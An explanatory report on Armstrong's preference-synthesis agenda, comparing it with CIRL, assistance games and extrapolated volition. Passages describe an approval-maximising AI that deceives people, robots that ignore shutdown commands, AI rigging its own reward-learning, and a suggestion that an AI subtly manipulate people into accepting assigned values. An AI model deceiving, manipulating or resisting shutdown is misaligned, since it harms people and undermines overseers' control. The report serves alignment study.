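In a follow-up post, Armstrong imagined that someone had already built an aligned AI and asked how they might have done it. He saw four natural routes, one of which was to find a grounded definition of human preferences. Anyone taking this route would have to define a preference, combine preferences that conflict or have gaps, and account for meta-preferences. The procedure would also have to reach an answer without getting stuck in a loop. This overall structure had come to seem inevitable to Armstrong, though he was not attached to his exact methods.

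This is nearly true by definition for that one route. It is harder to say whether the other routes avoid the same work, but Armstrong thought they mostly did not. He told the Future of Life Institute that, leaving aside a single trick or an AI that works only as a tool, alignment would require solving almost all of the problems in his agenda "directly or indirectly". He admitted that his claim depended heavily on that phrase.

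His best example was a low-impact AI, which is supposed to be safe because it avoids large effects on the world. Starting a nuclear war and switching on an orange light both have consequences that spread across the universe, and physics alone doesn't determine which one counts as high impact. The AI has to get that from human values. A commenter on the follow-up post disagreed that low impact required learning human values, and Armstrong clarified that it needed only the subset on which nearly everyone agrees, whatever their morals. If so, a low-impact AI needs far less than U_H, and its designers can skip most of the work of resolving one person's conflicting preferences.

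In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), Shah disagreed with the argument that any solution would need the agenda's core pieces. He did not think that people had to solve these problems before creating powerful AI, or that the solutions had to be explicit. For example, an AI might learn to handle conflicting preferences well even if no one could write down how it does so.

Skalse argues that an explicit objective will matter eventually. Imitation can produce a chess program about as good as the best human players, or slightly better if it combines their strengths. But he says a program needs something like a reward to maximise in order to invent new strategies and completely outclass people. He expects the same to hold in other fields, so at some point people will have to give an AI a reward function for a large, open-ended task. If he is right, someone will need to know whether that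 function is good enough, though it need not be a synthesis of everything a person values.

### Would a capable AI learn preferences anyway?

A commenter on the follow-up post argued that a superintelligent AI could work out human preferences for itself, so designers would only have to make sure it had an incentive to find out what people want and act on it. A second called this passing the buck, because it assumes the AI will stay aligned long enough to finish the job, and said people would at least need a theory of preferences good enough to judge whether the AI was going about it properly. The second commenter compared the current understanding of values to the foundations of mathematics 120 years earlier, which worked for most purposes but broke down under pressure.

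The first commenter could imagine trusting an AI without such a theory. If researchers understood agents and optimisation well enough, they might be able to direct all of an AI's effort toward "trying to help the human". The second commenter thought the difficulty was hidden in what the human wants. The first replied that it was hidden in the words "optimization", "try" and "help", and did not think defining "help" obviously required defining "want".

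Armstrong said that he too was aiming for an AI that would work out people's preferences, but that the Occam's razor result made this far from trivial. The commenter said that the result made it hard to build an explicit system for learning preferences, but not hard for a generally capable system to learn them. The commenter argued that a superintelligent AI built without any thought of human preferences would surely still know what people wanted, even if it didn't act on that knowledge.

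Armstrong thought an AI could not simply learn what humans want, because "what humans want" is undefined until someone adds an assumption that observation cannot supply. An AI could still learn what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection.

I think each side is right about part of this, and a smoker shows where they differ.

A capable AI could predict that a smoker will buy cigarettes, say she wants to quit, and want others to see her smoking as an addiction. No further fact about her would settle which of these reflects what she "really" wants. But the AI would also know how people ordinarily use the word "help", and most people would probably say that helping her means making it easier to quit. Ordinary usage can supply the missing assumption in familiar cases like this one, but it gives much less guidance in the unfamiliar cases that worried Armstrong most.

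Christiano had expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and asked what else people would need to know. Language models have made this question more pressing, because they learn much about human judgements from text. In *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), Steiner accepted that a model trained on what people write about values might eventually learn the process that produces such writing, but argued that it would not separate people's values from the limits of their thinking. Someone who wants a cure for cancer would not know which laboratory steps to endorse, so a model imitating their judgements might not endorse those steps either.

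Accurate prediction therefore supports the first commenter only up to a point. Armstrong would expect it too, since he agreed that an AI could learn what people say. And an AI that knows what people want may still not act on it. Steiner described an AI that maximises human approval on the assumption that nobody can be manipulated. It would deceive people and treat their high ratings as proof that they enjoyed it. The same AI might be able to explain why people object to manipulation, but that knowledge wouldn't change its behaviour unless its objective used it.

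The second commenter also defended the work as a hedge, arguing that developing a theory of preferences that proves unnecessary is better than lacking one that is needed. The first commenter replied that this was equally true of many other problems, such as detecting when a system is optimising for something. The second answered that almost nobody except Armstrong was working on preferences, and that researchers are not interchangeable, so those with the right skills and interest should pursue it. They eventually agreed that some people should do this work, but not that alignment depends on it. The hedging argument justifies having a few researchers work on the problem, but not making everyone else wait for them.

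### What Armstrong and Steiner did next

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the agenda was a pre-release, and that he would use the feedback to refine it into version 1. He does not appear to have released that version, but he published *Full toy model for preference learning*, about the robot that sorts bleggs and rubes. He had hoped to use a real machine learning agent with several overlapping and slightly contradictory models of the world, but could not find one transparent enough, so he made one up. The exercise made him think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

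It also showed how quickly a complete set of preferences can become incomplete. When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a rube and scale the reward accordingly, or put it in one of two spare bins for objects in between. The robot's existing preferences do not determine which option it should take. Armstrong left the choice to machine learning, the designers' defaults or the robot's meta-preferences.

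This problem became the main focus of his later work. By 2022 he had moved to the company Aligned AI. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he described "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down as an AI's understanding of the world changes. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts sensibly to the new situation.

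In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI is rewarded for pictures labelled "happy". At first, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Then the AI learns to change the text, so the words no longer match the faces. Armstrong's team published a benchmark that tests whether an AI can notice this kind of mismatch and generate several candidates for what its reward should now mean. Someone still has to decide whether the reward should depend on the face or the word.

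Even generating the candidates is hard. Armstrong described images with one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could classify the image by any curve of either digit, which gives hundreds of possible features. If the AI then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the useful distinction is between top and bottom.

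This approach needs less hand-built structure than the 2019 agenda, and it can start without any knowledge of human psychology. That makes it less vulnerable to the bitter lesson, although Armstrong was still considering some of his earlier ideas, such as fitting basic values to meta-preferences. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that the technique is necessary for alignment. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an index of his writing on the subject, calls it "necessary and almost sufficient", but results on simple image tasks are weak evidence for that claim. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extrapolating human values must succeed or fail, and that the question was more experimental than theoretical.

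Steiner stayed closer to the original aim with his 2022 plan to "solve value learning first", before anyone builds superintelligent AI. He argued that this would add little to the resources needed to build a safe AI, because the AI could learn about people from the same data it uses to learn about everything else. In his sketch, an AI generates a huge variety of models that predict the world and include claims about what someone values. It scores these models using labelled examples and some starting rules, then adjusts the rules to fit how the person wants to be modelled.

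The sketch relies on large-scale learning, as the bitter lesson recommends, but people still have to write the starting rules. Steiner listed the steps nobody knew how to carry out and called them "miracles". One was favouring models that describe values on a human scale instead of in terms of fundamental physics. He thought researchers could not yet design a satisfactory value learner even with infinite computing power.

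Armstrong did not claim that his plan was the only one that could work. He thought that training large language models on human preferences might be enough, but worried that each shortcut would create its own problems, until solving value learning properly became the faster option. His 50% confidence interval for when superintelligent AI would arrive was 2031 to 2049, which he thought left time for basic research. If it were coming much sooner, he would recommend trying to put humans in control of it and hoping for the best.

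## How does it compare with CIRL and indirect normativity?

Two older proposals are meant to avoid some of the work of defining and combining preferences that Armstrong's plan requires. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI helps a person while still learning what they want. Indirect normativity specifies a procedure for finding the right values, such as asking what people would want after long reflection, instead of specifying the values themselves.

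### How CIRL works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities when the human acts.

In their example, the pair make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every θ equally likely. It expects the human to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise.

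Suppose the human makes two staples. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) ÷ P(action)

The likelihood, P(action | θ), is 1 for every θ below 1/3 and 0 for the rest. The robot's belief is now spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It makes 90 staples because their expected reward is 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if working alone. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when a mixed batch would be worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 but leads the robot to make the mixed batch, which is worth 4.1 more.

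### The model of the human

In this example, the robot's conclusion depends heavily on the likelihood. A robot that expected the human to be contrary, making two staples only when θ is above 2/3, would see the same action, estimate θ at 5/6 and make 90 paperclips. If θ is really 1/6, those paperclips are worth 15 instead of the 75 the robot expects. Watching the human make staples again would not reveal the error, because both robots expect that action.

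This is the Occam's razor problem again. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the robot's task in CIRL as a problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that in such a problem, to calculate how likely some behaviour is under a given reward, an AI has to add up all the ways the person might turn rewards into actions, weighted by how probable each one is. The likelihood is undefined until someone supplies those probabilities. Applying this to CIRL is this report's inference from the papers, but it follows directly, because somebody has to tell the robot how humans choose.

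Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to make such a choice in their experiments, where a human steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. A setting, λ, controlled how close to perfect the robot expected the human to be. At zero, the robot treated the human's path as random and learned nothing. At very high values, it expected many different rewards to produce the same path, so it could not tell them apart. The robot did best with a value in between.

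Designers can also be wrong about whether people are trying to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does better if it wrongly assumes people aren't teaching it than if it wrongly assumes they are.

### Can people correct the AI's mistakes?

Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* presents Armstrong's agenda and the AI's uncertainty about the utility function as two possible responses to the difficulty of learning values. Shah thought an important advantage of the second approach was that it is interactive, so nobody has to write down a perfect utility function in advance. But he said it requires that the AI's initial beliefs include the true utility function and that its model of how behaviour relates to that function be correct. There must also be a true utility function that the human knows. Shah said this was not the case, although researchers were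 working on it.

Armstrong would reject the last condition too. On his view U_H has to be constructed, so no θ exists for the person to know.

Rohin Shah explained how uncertainty could make an AI accept correction, in a newsletter about *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which CIRL co-author Stuart Russell develops the idea. In the "off-switch game", a robot can take an action with an unknown payoff, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the robot thinks payoffs of +10 and −10 are equally likely. Acting and switching off both have an expected payoff of 0, but waiting has an expected payoff of 5, because a rational human will allow the action only if its payoff is +10.

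This protection can fail if the robot becomes confident about the wrong reward. Shah cited work by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with mistaken beliefs may ignore a shutdown command. He also discussed an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an AI will eventually learn all it can and then behave like any other maximiser. Shah thought this was a problem only if the AI's beliefs were wrong, since otherwise it would know by then that people do not want to be killed. Russell answered that the AI should never rule out a hypothesis, but Shah was unsure whether this was computationally feasible. He thought people might be able to correct errors in the model of human behaviour as they appeared, but it was not obvious to him that this would be enough.

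The two approaches could also complement each other. Armstrong's agenda allows for a version in which the AI keeps learning U_H as it acts, and his account of mental models could supply part of the likelihood that CIRL needs. Shah also suggested that an AI might use meta-preferences to decide which changes in a person's preferences to accept, which is close to how Armstrong uses them.

### When the AI can influence the answer

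An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may try to influence the learning process to make the goal easier. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had a forthcoming paper on how to limit this influence. The main example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent suggests. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor goal.

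If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable. If the parents always agree and the child does not know their view, asking either one only reveals a fact about the world. They call this process uninfluenceable.

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can choose to reverse the goal. Either way, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, so its choice doesn't change the average goal. But it would choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The paper offers a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

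By these definitions, CIRL does well in theory. θ is fixed before the game starts, so the robot can't change it and gains nothing by planning to push its own beliefs towards an easier goal. This comparison is a reconstruction, and it holds only if people have a fixed θ. If a question creates a new preference, a CIRL robot could mistake it for one that already existed.

### AssistanceZero

Researchers now usually call CIRL games "assistance games". For years they solved only small ones, because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes a lot of computation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger one based on the building game Minecraft. A person sees the blueprint of a house, and an AI assistant helps build it without seeing the blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each incorrect change loses one. There are more than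 10^400 possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

PPO, a standard learning algorithm, produced an assistant that did almost nothing, probably because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

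Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the AssistanceZero assistant with a simulated person. The assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3%. Sixteen real participants then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, whose helpfulness they rated out of 5. The average rating was 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When someone broke one block of a wall that was too tall, it removed the other extra blocks.

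This is good evidence that computation need not prevent large assistance games from working. It also shows how much the model of the human matters. Assistants did worst when they trained with simulated people who acted rationally or made only random errors. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of real players from 18 recorded sessions.

However, the experiment leaves out the hardest part of Armstrong's question. The researchers gave each player a blueprint, so every player had a definite goal and knew what it was. Because the researchers had chosen the goals, they could also learn how people act on them, but nobody can assign a person a complete set of values and watch how they behave.

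### Leaving the answer to reflection

The best-known form of indirect normativity is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes they would share.

Christiano described a more mathematical version in 2012. Designers would define a hypothetical person with enormous computing power and as much time to think as they liked. This person would write down a utility function, and the AI would maximise its best estimate of that function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the general approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worried that people's current values might be badly mistaken, so building them into an AI could make the mistakes permanent.

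Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that some approaches rely on "indirect proxies", such as putting Bostrom or a virtual copy of him in a room for 500 years and hoping for something aligned at the end. He contrasted these with his own direct approach of "doing everything the hard way".

One advantage of Christiano's version over the direct approach is that a simulated person can think about their own mistakes. Designers therefore do not have to separate that person's values from their errors in advance, so the Occam's razor result is no obstacle to the simulation. But they still have to assume that whatever the person writes after that thinking counts as what they value. This is also a normative assumption, and Armstrong had reasons to doubt it.

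### Armstrong's case against reflective equilibrium

In philosophy, a person reaches "reflective equilibrium" when they have revised their views until they all fit together. For Armstrong, this meant that a person's preferences agreed with their meta-preferences. He objected that consistency is too easy to achieve. Someone who cares about nothing is perfectly consistent, and very simple preferences are nearly as easy to reconcile. He saw no reason for messy human preferences to lead to a simple equilibrium, and thought that pushing them towards one risked losing things people value.

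He also argued that an equilibrium only has to satisfy its own standards, so it could be arbitrarily far from the values the person started with. If very different people ended up with similar values, he would take this as a sign that the process had thrown away most of what made them different.

His story of "Mahatma Armstrong" shows how this could happen. Armstrong wants to be more compassionate, so he becomes a version of himself who cares about more things. That version wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values insects as much as humans, and then rocks as well. Finally he removes humans because they can damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but nobody checks whether the original Armstrong would approve of the result. His remedy was to tie every later step to what the original Armstrong meant by compassion.

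Perry asked in the interview whether this simply favoured the person someone happens to be now. Armstrong replied that people have to start somewhere. He said he could become a Nazi under enough pressure, or a saint under other influences, so he could only use his current standards to decide which future selves to trust. He was willing to average his current preferences with "reasonable" future ones if someone could define "reasonable".

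The story is a good objection to using consistency as the only test, but it is less damaging to coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish, which could give the original Armstrong grounds to stop it before the rocks. The argument about similar endings also depends on Armstrong's view that there is no correct set of values to discover. Someone who believes in moral truth might expect careful thinkers to agree in the end, and could see that as a success.

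### What staying close to the person costs

Because Armstrong prefers to stay close to the starting point, a cruel person would get a cruel U_H, even though longer reflection might make that person kinder. Armstrong left this problem for the stage at which people combine their utility functions, where he suggested removing preferences for harming others. He admitted that the boundary was unclear. Enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seems fine, but wanting to lower the opponent into boiling acid does not.

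Armstrong was more worried that people would reject the values a machine assigned to them. He compared this to Gödel's self-referential statements, because a person can prefer not to have any preferences that the procedure produces. If the procedure includes this preference, it undermines its own result. Armstrong suggested involving people in constructing U_H. He also thought that, if U_H was safe enough, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI should not just let people change U_H, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

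CIRL partly avoids this confrontation, because the robot can keep helping and learning without presenting a final list of someone's values. Extrapolated volition seems to face the same problem as much as U_H does, because people might well refuse to be governed by the wishes of an extrapolated self they have not become.

Moral growth was Armstrong's other main conceptual worry. A fixed U_H allows some growth. A person who wants everyone to flourish, for example, could become an anarchist after learning that anarchism achieves this. Armstrong also considered making people gradually less selfish on a schedule, but thought this felt like cheating because they would already know where they would end up. Indirect normativity handles growth more naturally because it is part of the procedure, but the procedure then has to distinguish growth from the drift in the Mahatma story.

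### Has extrapolated volition been an excuse?

A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up post called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) a placeholder and "wishful thinking". The commenter thought it had probably become the biggest obstacle to work on defining preferences, because many people said they could "just do CEV" and turned to other problems. Another commenter had rarely met that attitude and had instead found that people saw the question of what humans want as political and messy, and preferred to work out first how to give an AI any preferences at all. Both were speaking from personal experience, so the exchange does not show which attitude was more common. The second commenter added that the two problems affect each other, since the form of human preferences determines what an AI must be able to accept.

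A commenter on the original agenda wanted to hand the research itself over to a language model. If the model could imitate a person's inner monologue well enough, it could simulate a team of researchers who would solve AI safety without time pressure. The simulated researchers' preferences would not need to be more stable than those of real people, and anyone could read the monologue to check whether they were planning a betrayal. This resembles Christiano's hypothetical thinker, though the commenter did not make that comparison. It would postpone the need for U_H, but only if the imitation stayed faithful over long periods of thought and the monologue showed what was driving the model's behaviour.
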